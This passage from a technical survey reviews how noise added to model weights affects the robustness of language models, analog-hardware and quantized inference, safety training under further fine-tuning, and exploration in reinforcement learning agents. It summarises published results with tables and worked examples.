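| SAM, quarter of the batch for the perturbation | One number per weight | 1.25 | Clean accuracy |
| Functional-SAM | One number per weight | 2 | Loss on clean text |
| NoisyTune | None | 1 | Clean accuracy |
| SL-SAM | Less than SAM | About 1.5 at best | Clean task performance |
| LoRA with SAM on $A$ and $B$ | One number per trained weight | 2 | Clean accuracy |
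| LoRA with SAM on the full matrix | One number per weight | 2 | Clean accuracy |
| Flat-LoRA | One number per neuron and a seed | 1.02 | Clean accuracy |

### What a direct test would have to beat

The obvious alternative to weight perturbation is training on corrupted text. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted inputs, fine-tuned models at several corruption rates. In one setting, a model trained at a 50% rate could tolerate 90% corruption before its accuracy fell to half, compared with 40% for the original model, and its accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 99.7%. Training at a 90% rate reduced accuracy on clean inputs to 60.0%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary language tasks, the gains were less uniform. They were clearest for factual questions and for spelling errors, replaced words and missing words, and smaller on two tests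 of science and everyday reasoning.

A useful experiment would fine-tune copies of one model in four ways with equal computation: normally, with DAMP, with Flat-LoRA's noise, and on damaged text. It would test typos that preserve the number of tokens separately from typos that change it. If weight noise helped only with typos that preserve the number, the length mismatch would be the likely obstacle. Equal gains on clean and damaged text would suggest that the noise improves learning in general. A gain on both kinds of typo, with clean accuracy unchanged, would be the first good evidence that DAMP's benefit extends to text.

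## Robustness to later changes in a language model's weights

Developers change a trained model's weights when they round them to save memory, load them onto analog chips that store them imprecisely, or train the model further. Adding noise to the weights during training imitates these changes directly, instead of serving as a substitute for damage to the text, though how closely it imitates them depends on the change.

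| Change | Size | Direction | Known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | At most half a rounding step per weight | Fixed by the weights and the rounding method | Yes |
| Analog hardware | Varies between chips and over time | Mostly random | Only its statistics |
| Further training | Grows with the learning rate and the number of steps | Follows the gradient of the new loss | Only if the developer controls the new data |

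### Rounding

Suppose a quantizer stores each weight in the row $(0.31,\,-0.12,\,0.04,\,0.70)$ in 4 bits, as a whole number from −7 to 7. If the largest weight is stored as 7, the step size is $\Delta=0.1$, and rounding to the nearest step gives $(0.3,\,-0.1,\,0,\,0.7)$. No weight moves by more than half a step. With 3 bits, the numbers run only from −3 to 3, so the step size grows to about 0.23 and the row becomes $(0.23,\,-0.23,\,0,\,0.70)$, which nearly doubles the magnitude of the second weight.

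If the errors spread evenly between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$, their variance is $\Delta^2/12$. The earlier formula for additive noise then gives an expected rise in the loss of

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{24}\sum_i H_{ii}.$$

Going from 4 bits to 3 in the example multiplies this by more than five. The sum also shows that weights with high curvature matter most. Wang and Yang (2024), in *Taming Sensitive Weights*, call these weights outliers and report that they are typically more than 100 times as sensitive as the rest. Other methods keep such weights at higher precision, but mixing precisions slows the hardware down. Wang and Yang's method, Noise Perturbation Fine-tuning (NPFT), tries to make the outliers less sensitive instead:

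1. Run a few short texts from C4, the web-text collection, through the model, and use each weight's squared gradient as an estimate of its curvature.
2. Select the most sensitive weights, which were 0.5% of the total for OPT models and 0.05% for LLaMA.
3. Add random noise $z$ to these weights and train a LoRA correction $BA$ to minimize $L(W+z+BA)+\tfrac12L(W+BA)$.
4. Merge the correction into the model and quantize it with any standard method.

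The table gives their results for LLaMA2-7B at about 4 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error, and SqueezeLLM uses unevenly spaced values.

| Quantization method | Perplexity on C4 | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.97 | 5.47 |
| Round-to-nearest | 7.72 | 6.12 |
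| Round-to-nearest after NPFT | 7.42 | 6.08 |
| GPTQ | 7.42 | 5.90 |
| GPTQ after NPFT | 7.40 | 5.94 |
| SqueezeLLM | 7.12 | 5.62 |
| SqueezeLLM after NPFT | 7.08 | 5.60 |

Wang and Yang claim that NPFT brings simple rounding "on par with GPTQ". This is true on C4, but on WikiText NPFT closed only 0.04 of the 0.22 gap. The models were also fine-tuned on C4 text, so ordinary fine-tuning may account for some of the gain there. The main tables don't include a model fine-tuned in the same way without noise, so they can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the fine-tuning.

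The results on transfer are more encouraging for OPT-1.3B, a smaller and older model. Training with NPFT on C4 lowered the rounded model's perplexity on WikiText from 48.19 to 36.30. Using a better rounding method helped far more, since GPTQ reached 15.47 without any noise training. With simple rounding at 3 bits, LLaMA2-7B remained useless even after NPFT lowered its perplexity on C4 from 404 to 224.

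It is unclear how closely the noise has to imitate rounding. Wang and Yang's derivation uses uniform noise within half a rounding step, but their published pseudocode draws it from the full range of weights in a channel, which is about 15 times wider than a 4-bit step. On OPT-1.3B, uniform noise lowered perplexity on C4 from 24.68 to 21.74 and Gaussian noise to 22.09, so the exact distribution seems to matter little.

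A developer can compute rounding error exactly, so quantization-aware training, which uses the rounded weights in the forward pass, is more direct than adding random noise. One such method, EfficientQAT, reached a perplexity of 5.53 on WikiText at 4 bits and 5.81 at 3 bits, compared with 5.60 and 6.12 for NPFT followed by SqueezeLLM. EfficientQAT took 4.8 hours for each bit-width, whereas about an hour of NPFT was enough for both. Random noise is therefore mainly a faster substitute for training on the actual rounding error.

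### Analog hardware

With an analog chip, nobody can compute the error beforehand. The chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory device. An input voltage produces a current through each device proportional to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up along a wire to give a weighted sum. This avoids moving weights between memory and processor. However, programming a device leaves a small error, reading it adds noise, and its conductance can drift over time. The converters between digital and analog signals also round and clip values.

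*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) adapted two small language models to these errors. The original model generated 20 billion tokens of text, and a copy then learned to match its output probabilities while training simulated the chip. Every forward pass added Gaussian noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of 2–3% of the largest weight in its channel. After every update, the method clipped unusually large weights. It also rounded inputs and outputs to 8 bits.

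The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, in percent. The chip noise is based on programming errors measured on a 64-core chip, and each score under that noise is an average over ten random draws. LLM-QAT is a form of quantization-aware training, while SpinQuant rotates and rounds a model after training.

| Model | Version | No weight noise | Chip noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 70.0 | 62.0 |
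| Phi-3-mini | LLM-QAT, 4 bits | 65.7 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | SpinQuant, 4 bits | 67.6 | 43.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | Trained with noise and clipping | 68.4 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Original | 45.5 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | LLM-QAT, 4 bits | 40.2 | 37.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SpinQuant, 4 bits | 42.4 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Trained with noise and clipping | 43.2 | 40.9 |

A model can tolerate rounding without tolerating hardware noise. Phi-3-mini quantized with SpinQuant lost only 2.4 points from rounding but another 24 from chip noise. Büchel and colleagues argue that quantization-aware training overfits to its own fixed rounding error. The Phi-3-mini results support this, since the model trained with LLM-QAT lost 5.1 points under chip noise and the noise-trained model lost only 2.2. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, both lost 2.3 points, and the noise-trained model scored higher under noise only because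 it also scored higher without it.

Noise training did transfer to quantization. When Büchel and colleagues quantized the noise-trained Phi-3-mini to 4 bits with simple round-to-nearest, it averaged 66.6%, compared with 65.6% for LLM-QAT. SpinQuant scored 67.6%, but only by recomputing its input ranges for every token, which is inefficient in hardware.

In separate tests, Büchel and colleagues found that clipping helped more than noise injection and that the combination worked best. The chip maps the largest weight to its highest conductance, so one large weight squeezes all the others into a small part of the range. If the noise is 3% of the largest weight and that weight is 1.0, a weight of 0.1 receives noise worth 30% of its size. Clipping the largest weight to 0.4 reduces this to 12%, without making the loss any flatter.

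One can also shrink the largest weights without training. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, rotate each weight matrix before storing it and undo the rotation digitally afterwards. For a rotation $R$,

$$Wx=R^\top\big((RW)\,x\big),$$

so on perfect hardware nothing changes. But a rotation can turn a column $(4,\,0,\,0,\,0)$ into $(2,\,2,\,2,\,2)$, which halves the largest weight and therefore the noise. Their full method also rotates the inputs and subtracts each input's average value, whose fixed contribution they compute digitally.

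In a simulation that reproduced Büchel and colleagues' test, unmodified Phi-3-mini scored 72.9%, the rotated version 78.4% and the noise-trained version 79.7%. For Llama-3.2-1B, the scores were 36.4%, 42.8% and 45.5%. Rotation thus gave 70–80% of the improvement from noise training without training any weights. Büchel and colleagues had used 96 graphics processors for about 230 hours to train Phi-3-mini. But the rotations have to suit the chip. QuaRot, a rotation method for digital quantization, scored up to 44 points lower on simulated arrays.

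In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) train with less compute by keeping the pretrained weights fixed on the chip and training only LoRA weights under hardware noise. They report that reshaping the inputs to reduce errors improved this fine-tuning on Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Random noise suits analog hardware better than it suits rounding, but the right distribution is hard to choose. On the chip Büchel and colleagues modelled, small weights receive the most noise relative to their size, so purely multiplicative noise, like DAMP's, would understate the effect on them. The noise also changes during use. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (Wang et al., 2025) trains image classifiers to handle changing noise, and reports that robustness rose from 79.3% with conventional noise training to 97.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 32.4%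 to 99.7% on Tiny ImageNet.

The damage also depends on which layers receive the noise. Rahman and Qian found in *Attention Under Attack* that the layers that compute queries, keys and values were the most sensitive parts of pretrained transformers. This fits the earlier calculation for queries and keys, whose errors multiply in the attention score, but that calculation does not explain why the value layers are sensitive.

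### Diffusion language models under weight noise

How well a model tolerates hardware noise may depend on how it generates text as well as on how it was trained. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, and a wrong token becomes part of the context for every later token. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, beginning with the positions where it is most confident. *Beyond Autoregression* compares the two kinds of model, neither trained with noise.

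Its simulations multiply every weight and bias in the affected layers by a random factor near 1 and keep the factors fixed throughout a test, as they would be on a chip programmed once. In the hybrid measurements below, analog chips computed the linear layers, with noise equivalent to about 15% of each weight, and digital hardware computed the rest.

| Size | Model | Measure | Digital | Analog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
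| 45 million | Autoregressive | Loss | 3.412 | 3.451 |
| 45 million | Diffusion | Loss | 3.465 | 3.494 |
| 125 million | Autoregressive | Loss | 3.183 | 3.207 |
| 125 million | Diffusion | Loss | 3.236 | 3.242 |
| 8 billion | Llama-3 (autoregressive) | GSM8K accuracy (%) | 74.8 | 51.2 |
| 8 billion | LLaDA (diffusion) | GSM8K accuracy (%) | 70.2 | 62.8 |

The large gap between the 8-billion-parameter models is hard to interpret because Llama-3 was trained on 6.5 times as much text and received eight worked examples in its prompt instead of five. The smaller pairs are a better comparison because the models in each pair were matched in size and training. Noise raised the loss of the 125-million-parameter autoregressive model by 0.75% and that of its diffusion counterpart by 0.19%. At 45 million parameters, the increases were 1.14% and 0.84%. As with the large models, noise hurt the autoregressive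 models more, but the gap was much smaller.

*Beyond Autoregression* attributes the diffusion model's advantage to fixing uncertain tokens later, when it has more context. That cannot explain the advantage in the matched comparison, because the loss measures predictions on existing text and the model's own mistakes never enter the context.

Experiments that forced the diffusion model to finalize a token early or late provide better evidence for the explanation. Waiting until round 8 instead of round 0 reduced later mismatches from 0.835 to 0.265 in the 45-million-parameter model. Drawing new noise in every round gave no consistent benefit, so the model was not simply averaging out its errors. More rounds also helped LLaDA, which lost 40.4% of its accuracy to noise with 64 rounds but only 3.9% with 512, though generation time rose from 0.73 to 5.58 seconds.

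### Sensitivity after long pretraining

Llama-3's longer training may explain part of its larger drop. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that language models become more sensitive to weight changes as pretraining continues. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added Gaussian noise to the trained weights, scaling it to each weight group's spread at the start of training, and measured perplexity on the same kind of text.

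For noise of a given size, perplexity rose more in the models with longer pretraining. At first, the improvement from pretraining outweighed this extra damage. Past a certain point the damage was larger, and the noisy model got worse with more pretraining even though the clean one kept improving. With larger noise, this point came earlier.

Springer and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength $s$ removes $s^2$ from the clean loss. But the weights that represent the feature also amplify noise, which adds $2d\gamma^2s$ in a network of width $d$ with noise variance $\gamma^2$. The change in the noisy loss is therefore about

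$$(2d\gamma^2-s)\,s.$$

If $2d\gamma^2=0.5$, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the noisy loss by 3, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Only weak features remain to be learned late in training, so learning each one slightly improves the clean model but worsens the noisy one. Real language models are not linear, so this calculation makes the effect plausible but does not predict when it will appear.

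Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern in the small models. A lower learning rate could reduce the damage, but sometimes only because the model learned the new task less well. Even with the learning rate tuned for each model, long pretraining eventually led to worse results on some tasks.

The effect also appeared in OLMo-1B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. After the same instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Those checkpoints came from a single run, so they also differed in their final learning rate, a problem the small-model experiments avoid. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. A larger model may need more text to reach the turning point, but the experiments don't establish this.

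Noise and fine-tuning produced similar curves here, but a model that is robust to one may not be robust to the other. In *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training*, Lin, Zhang and Xu (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on reasoning problems to predict either every token or only the answer. They report that the models trained on every token were more robust to random noise in their weights, but forgot more of the original task when fine-tuned on a related one.

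For example, suppose a model has a million weights, and its loss has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and is flat in all others. A random change of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.0005 on average, but a change of the same length along the sharp direction raises it by 500. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of a new loss, which may or may not point along the sharp direction, so a fine-tuning change of this length could raise the original loss by any amount up to 500.

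### Keeping safety training

Later weight changes can also affect a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Büchel and colleagues tested this with XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. With chip noise, the original Phi-3-mini refused 73.3% of the harmful prompts, down from 82.0%. It also refused 11.4% of the harmless prompts, down from 18.4%, so the noise mostly made it less likely to refuse prompts of either kind. The standard deviation between noise draws was 6.7 points, so one chip could be noticeably less safe than another running the same model. After noise training, the model refused 81.5% of harmful prompts without chip noise and 80.7% with it.

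Llama-3.2-1B did not show the same loss. It refused 77.0% of harmful prompts without noise and 79.1% with it, a difference well within the variation between draws. Noise training raised its refusals of harmful prompts to 88.5%, but it also doubled refusals of harmless ones, from 8.0% to 16.4%, so at least part of the change is a general increase in the tendency to refuse.

Further training is harder to withstand than chip noise because its updates can keep pushing the model in the same direction. Perturbation-aware alignment therefore trains the model against a worst-case weight change instead of a random one. It applies SAM's objective to the loss on safe answers to harmful requests, to try to keep that loss low after any weight change of length $\rho$ or less. Latent adversarial training applies the worst-case change to hidden states instead. Another method simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning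 during safety training and penalizes the model if that step makes harmful answers much more probable.

Unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a model, faces a similar problem because further training may bring the knowledge back. Let $L_{\text{forget}}$ be low when the model can't produce the unwanted material, and let $L_{\text{keep}}$ measure its performance on everything else. Sharpness-aware unlearning minimizes

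$$\max_{\|\xi\|\le\rho}L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\xi)+\lambda L_{\text{keep}}(\theta).$$

Only the forgetting term needs the perturbation, since the aim is to make the removal last.

Both objectives protect against weight changes only up to length $\rho$, but fine-tuning can move the weights further. Suppose $\rho=0.1$ and each update moves the weights by 0.01. It would take about 100 updates in random directions to move the weights by $\rho$, but only 10 in the same direction. Even within $\rho$, the search finds only an approximate worst case.

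Springer and colleagues' results are a further reason for caution, although they measured general language ability, not safety. Higher learning rates damaged their models more, so a defence that survives fine-tuning at a low learning rate may fail at a higher one. In their linear model, a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting point delays the damage but makes the new task harder to learn. The penalty also works only if whoever fine-tunes the model chooses to use it.

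A convincing test of these defences would therefore vary the learning rate, the amount of training and the data, and let testers adapt to the defence, as fair tests of robustness to adversarial inputs do. It would also measure how often the model refuses both harmful and harmless prompts, and check that it can still learn legitimate new tasks.

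## Parameter noise in reinforcement learning agents

Researchers add noise to an agent's weights to improve exploration or robustness. Exploration means trying varied behaviour during training to discover actions that earn more reward. Robustness means keeping a high return when conditions change later. Evidence for one doesn't carry over to the other, because an agent can explore well under heavy noise and still fail when a sensor degrades. Most experiments with weight noise in agents have measured exploration.

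### Holding the noise for an episode

Agents usually explore by adding noise to their actions. DQN (deep Q-network), known for learning Atari games, estimates the return from each possible action and normally takes the one with the highest estimate. To explore, it takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$, a rule called $\epsilon$-greedy. Agents with continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, often add fresh Gaussian noise at every step.

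Noise drawn independently for each action tends to cancel out. If such noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the shifts over 100 actions typically add up to about 2, while a constant shift of 0.2 would add up to 20. Some tasks also require the exploratory action to depend on the state. For example, a car in a valley whose engine is too weak to climb the hill directly must rock back and forth to build up speed, so pushing constantly in one direction fails. But if the policy sets the push to a weight times the current velocity, increasing that weight makes the car push whichever way it is already rolling, and each swing takes it higher.

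Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, used weight noise to produce this kind of consistent behaviour. For algorithms that learn from stored experience, their method has four steps:

1. At the start of an episode, draw noise and set $\tilde\theta=\theta+\sigma\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$.
2. Act with the noisy weights $\tilde\theta$ for the whole episode and store what happens.
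3. Train the clean weights $\theta$ on the stored experience.
4. At regular intervals, measure how far the noise moves the actions. If the distance is below a threshold, multiply $\sigma$ by 1.01; otherwise divide it by 1.01.

The noise scale $\sigma$ has to adapt because the same value may barely affect one network and disrupt another, and a network may become more sensitive as it learns. For continuous actions, the distance between the clean and perturbed policies is the root-mean-square difference between their actions. If the noise shifts two action components by 0.1 and 0.3, the distance is 0.22, which exceeds a threshold of 0.2, so $\sigma$ shrinks by about 1%. Setting the threshold to the standard deviation of ordinary action noise makes the two kinds of noise comparable in strength. Plappert and colleagues also put normalization between the perturbed layers so that one scale suits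 all of them.

DDPG is a continuous control algorithm that trains one network to act and another to estimate returns. In experiments on HalfCheetah, DDPG agents with action noise or no noise quickly settled on flipping onto their backs and wiggling forward. Agents with parameter noise began the same way but then found a better way to move. Action noise that drifts slowly over time did not help agents escape this behavior, so the persistence of parameter noise alone doesn't explain the result. On most other ordinary control tasks, DDPG did about as well without any noise, which makes those tasks a poor test of exploration.

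Parameter noise had a clearer advantage when rewards were rare. It was the only kind of noise that let DDPG learn to swing up a pole and drive a car up a hill. In a version of HalfCheetah that gives a reward only beyond a certain distance, DDPG found the reward but never learned a successful policy. All the methods failed on a task in which a simulated swimmer collects targets.

The Atari results were more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. Plappert and colleagues report that parameter noise often outperformed $\epsilon$-greedy, but they base this on learning curves measured while the agents were still exploring. In their table of final scores with exploration switched off, parameter noise scored higher in 8 of 21 games, lower in 11 and the same in two. Six of the 11 losses were under 5%, while some gains were large, such as from 250 to 1,310 in Frostbite. The average benefit is hard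 to judge with only three random seeds per game. Parameter noise also scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for requiring long exploration.

*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) concluded from other studies that noise held fixed for an episode has consistently matched or beaten action noise in continuous control. The paper makes this claim only briefly and does not test it on robots, since it proposes its own form of parameter noise for language models.

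### Learned noise in NoisyNets

Plappert and colleagues use one noise scale for all the perturbed weights. Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, gave each weight its own scale and let training adjust it. In their method, NoisyNet, a noisy weight is

$$\theta_i=\mu_i+\sigma_i\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is random with mean zero. Gradient descent changes both $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ to reduce the average loss under the noise. For small independent noise, the expansion used earlier for additive noise gives a rise in the loss of $\tfrac12\sum_i\sigma_i^2H_{ii}$. Its derivative with respect to $\sigma_i$ is $\sigma_iH_{ii}$, so training shrinks the noise where the loss curves upward and increases it where the loss curves downward.

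In DQN, the loss is the squared difference between the estimated return and a target. The last layer is linear, so noise there leaves the average estimate unchanged and only adds variance, which always raises the average loss. Training should therefore shrink this noise, possibly to zero. Noise in the second-to-last layer passes through a nonlinear function and can change the average estimate, so it may grow. Measurements on five Atari games fit this explanation. Noise in the last layer fell in all five games, while noise in the second-to-last layer fell in two and rose in three.

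With the scale set this way, the noise could fade before the agent has found a good strategy. DQN's loss measures prediction error on past experience, so it doesn't account for whether the noise leads to useful discoveries.

Fortunato and colleagues tested NoisyNet on 57 Atari games. The table gives median scores, where 0 is random play and 100 is human play. Dueling is a variant of DQN, and A3C is a policy-gradient algorithm.

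| Algorithm | Ordinary exploration | NoisyNet | How long one noise draw lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 83 | 123 | One action |
| Dueling | 132 | 172 | One action |
| A3C | 80 | 94 | A rollout of several steps |

The gains are 40, 40 and 14 points. The paper's text gives them as 18 to 48 percentage points, but those figures are relative improvements in percent.

The last column doesn't fit the usual explanation for NoisyNet, that one change to the weights can produce consistent behaviour over many steps. Fortunato and colleagues motivate the method this way, but their DQN agents gained the most despite drawing new noise before every action, so consistency over time can't explain those gains. Noise that varies with the state might help even for a single action, or it might improve learning in some way unrelated to exploration. Fortunato and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate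 the two effects.

Later work supports NoisyNet as a useful component but not a complete solution. *Rainbow* (2017), which combined several improvements to DQN, performed worse overall when $\epsilon$-greedy replaced the learned noise. Scores dropped sharply in several games and rose slightly in others. In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) kept NoisyNet in a much stronger agent but added $\epsilon$-greedy exploration for the first 100 million of 200 million frames. Their ablations covered only the six components they had added to Rainbow, so the results don't show how much the noise contributed.

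### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) use weight noise to estimate how to update a policy's weights. They run many noisy copies of the policy and move its weights towards those of the copies with higher returns. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that ES could train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots.

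Let $F(\theta)$ be the return of a policy with weights $\theta$. ES maximizes the average return under Gaussian weight noise:

$$J_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]=\int F(\phi)\,p_\theta(\phi)\,d\phi.$$

Here $\phi=\theta+\sigma\varepsilon$ stands for the noisy weights and $p_\theta$ for their density, a Gaussian centred on $\theta$. Inside the integral, only the density depends on $\theta$, and its gradient is $p_\theta\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$. For this Gaussian, $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\phi)=(\phi-\theta)/\sigma^2=\varepsilon/\sigma$. Substituting gives

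$$\nabla_\theta J_\sigma(\theta)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big].$$

The formula contains no derivative of $F$, so it works even when a tiny change in a weight changes the return abruptly. Salimans and colleagues draw noise in opposite pairs to reduce the variance of the estimate. Suppose a policy has one weight, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.8$, so the pair shifts the weight up and down by 0.4. If the return is 7 after the upward shift and 5 after the downward one, the estimated gradient is $(7-5)\times0.8/(2\times0.5)=1.6$, and the weight increases.

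Averaging over noise also changes which policies have the highest return. Suppose the return is 10 on a narrow peak of total width 0.1 and zero around it. With the weight at the centre of the peak and $\sigma=0.5$, the noisy weight lands on the peak about 8% of the time, for an average return of 0.8. With the weight at the centre of a plateau of height 8 and width 2, the noisy weight lands on the plateau about 95% of the time, for an average of 7.6. ES therefore favours the plateau, even though the peak's return is 2 higher without noise. If $\sigma$ were below about 0.04, ES would favour the peak.

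*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used landscapes with two weights to show that this preference can help or hurt. On a slope with several small peaks, large noise carried ES past local optima that trapped ordinary gradient ascent. On a ridge that narrowed towards the best solutions, large noise stopped ES partway, while gradient ascent reached the end. On a ring-shaped landscape, ES settled in the hole in the middle because most of its noisy copies landed on the ring, which made the average return high. The central policy, which a developer would normally deploy, had the lowest return.

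The title of Lehman and colleagues' paper refers to the finite-difference method, which estimates a gradient by making tiny changes to the parameters and measuring the effect. In response, *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that the ES and finite-difference estimates become the same when both use the same random changes and enough samples. The proof works because subtracting the unperturbed return $F(\theta)$ from every noisy return does not change the ES estimate on average. But if the finite-difference method uses changes as large as those in ES, it also estimates the gradient of the averaged return. The preference for plateaus therefore depends on the size of the noise rather than on which of the two methods is used.

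ES requires a lot of data. With about three times as many frames as A3C, it did better in 23 of 51 Atari games and worse in 28. Plappert and colleagues report that DQN with parameter noise outperformed ES in 15 of 21 games with 25 times less data, though their table shows 13 wins and two ties. DQN with $\epsilon$-greedy also beat ES in 12 of those games, so most of this efficiency comes from DQN rather than the noise. The main practical advantage of ES was speed on many machines. It learned to make a simulated humanoid walk in 10 minutes with 1,440 processor cores, compared with about 11 hours on a single 18-core machine.

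### Whether noise for exploration also brings robustness

Noise can make the trained policy more tolerant of changes to its weights only if the training objective includes the noise. With DQN or DDPG, parameter noise affects which experience the agent collects, but steps 3 and 4 above don't penalize the clean policy if it performs worse when its weights are perturbed. The policy-gradient version does, because it computes the gradient at the noisy weights.

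| Method | Noise redrawn | Noise scale | What the trained weights optimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian action noise with DDPG | Every step | Fixed | Objective without weight noise |
| Parameter noise with DQN or DDPG | Every episode | Adapted to the change in actions | Objective without weight noise |
| Parameter noise with policy gradients | Every episode | Adapted to the change in actions | Average return under weight noise |
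| NoisyNet-DQN | Every action | Learned for each weight | Average prediction loss under weight noise |
| ES | Every episode | Fixed | Average return under weight noise |

Lehman and colleagues tested whether policies trained with ES tolerate weight noise better than policies trained with other methods. They trained policies to make a simulated humanoid walk: ten with ES; ten with TRPO, a policy-gradient method without weight noise; and ten with a genetic algorithm, which copies the best policies with small random changes. Each policy was a network of about 167,000 weights, and training stopped at a return of about 6,000. They then made 1,000 noisy copies of each policy, ran each copy 100 times, and divided the median return of the copies by the return of the original.

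ES policies kept significantly more of their return than TRPO policies under noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. They were also more robust than the genetic algorithm's policies, even when those were tested only with the noise used in their own training, which was nine times smaller. So random changes during training were not enough to produce the same robustness. The genetic algorithm evaluates each altered policy by its own return, whereas ES evaluates a policy by the average return of its neighbours. Lehman and colleagues do not explain why TRPO's policies were also more robust than the genetic algorithm's.

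The test used the same noise level that ES had trained with, so it doesn't show whether the agents tolerate other disturbances. Part of the advantage could also come from larger weights, which additive noise disturbs proportionally less. Lehman and colleagues did not test changed sensors or physics, and they leave robustness to noise in the environment for future work.

There is weak evidence that parameter noise protects agents against altered observations. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, attacked DQN agents in three Atari games with the fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by at most 1/255. Agents trained with NoisyNet lost less performance than ordinary agents in all three games. However, the study compared only two agents per method in each game and used a one-step attack. An attacker could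 also average gradients over the noise if it remains active during play. This technique exposed the false robustness of noisy image classifiers.

Disturbing the system directly may be a simpler way to achieve robustness. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) trained a controller with random perturbations of the control input. Larger perturbations lowered the controller's reward but increased its stability margin, which measures how much the system's response can change before control becomes unstable. An agent that explores with noise can avoid this loss of reward by switching the noise off after training, but a robust policy may permanently earn less reward.

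### Why methods from vision need changes

An agent generates its own training data, so if noise makes a robot fall immediately, the robot collects data only about falling. Salimans and colleagues had a similar problem on Atari, where some noisy networks took the same action in every state. They fixed this in most games with a form of normalization that made the networks more sensitive to their input.

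Returns are also noisier than a classifier's loss. Two runs of the same policy can earn different returns, so a noisy copy may score well by luck. Salimans and colleagues replace the returns with their ranks to limit the effect of outliers. Even so, the humanoid policies that Lehman and colleagues studied needed 10,000 episodes per update. Smaller weight noise might not make learning easier, because its effect on the return could be too small to detect among random differences between episodes.

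The time scale of the noise affects learning as well as exploration. The variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the episode's length, because every action adds variance. ES avoids this growth by drawing its noise once per episode. But it then attributes everything that happened in the episode to that one draw, which wastes information about individual actions.

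Noise also has different effects on policy networks and on value networks, which estimate returns. Adding 5 to the estimated return of every action doesn't change the agent's choice, but if two estimates are 10.0 and 10.1, a change of 0.2 in one can reverse it. Plappert and colleagues therefore gave their Atari agents a separate policy output, trained it to match DQN's preferred action, and perturbed only that part of the network.

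Noise in a value network can also distort its training targets, because DQN's target includes the highest estimate in the next state. If two actions are both worth 10 and their estimates carry independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the higher estimate averages about 10.6. NoisyNet-DQN uses separate noise draws for the estimate and the target, which prevents bias from shared noise but not this overestimation.

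### Multiplicative noise for agents

One literature search found no test of DAMP-style multiplicative weight noise in agents, though it could have missed one. NoisyNet also gives each weight its own noise scale, but it doesn't keep that scale proportional to the weight. Its noise also starts much larger. In the DQN version, the initial standard deviation is about 80% of the average weight's magnitude, compared with 10% for DAMP on ResNet50.

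Some sensor faults fit DAMP's argument better than blurred photographs or misspelt text do. Suppose a miscalibrated sensor reads 10% too high for a whole episode. Since $w\,(1.1x)=(1.1w)\,x$, multiplying every first-layer weight on that input by 1.1 has the same effect, whatever the reading. To imitate this fault, the noise should use one factor per sensor for the whole episode, whereas DAMP's factors are independent. Additive sensor noise redrawn at each step would require different factors each time.

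An experiment could compare shared and independent factors, each held for one step or for an episode. It should measure the return with the weight noise switched off, once with working sensors and once with miscalibrated ones, so that better exploration isn't mistaken for robustness.

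## Flat rewards and robustness to a changed environment

Lehman and colleagues left open whether policies that tolerate weight noise also tolerate a changed environment. *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) examines this question in agents trained with SAM. It also offers a proof that a policy whose return is flat in its weights tolerates altered actions, but its experiments are more convincing than the proof.

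### Robust decision problems

A robust decision problem asks for the policy that earns the most in the worst environment from a given set. If $\mathcal P$ is the set of transition probabilities that the designer considers possible, the objective is

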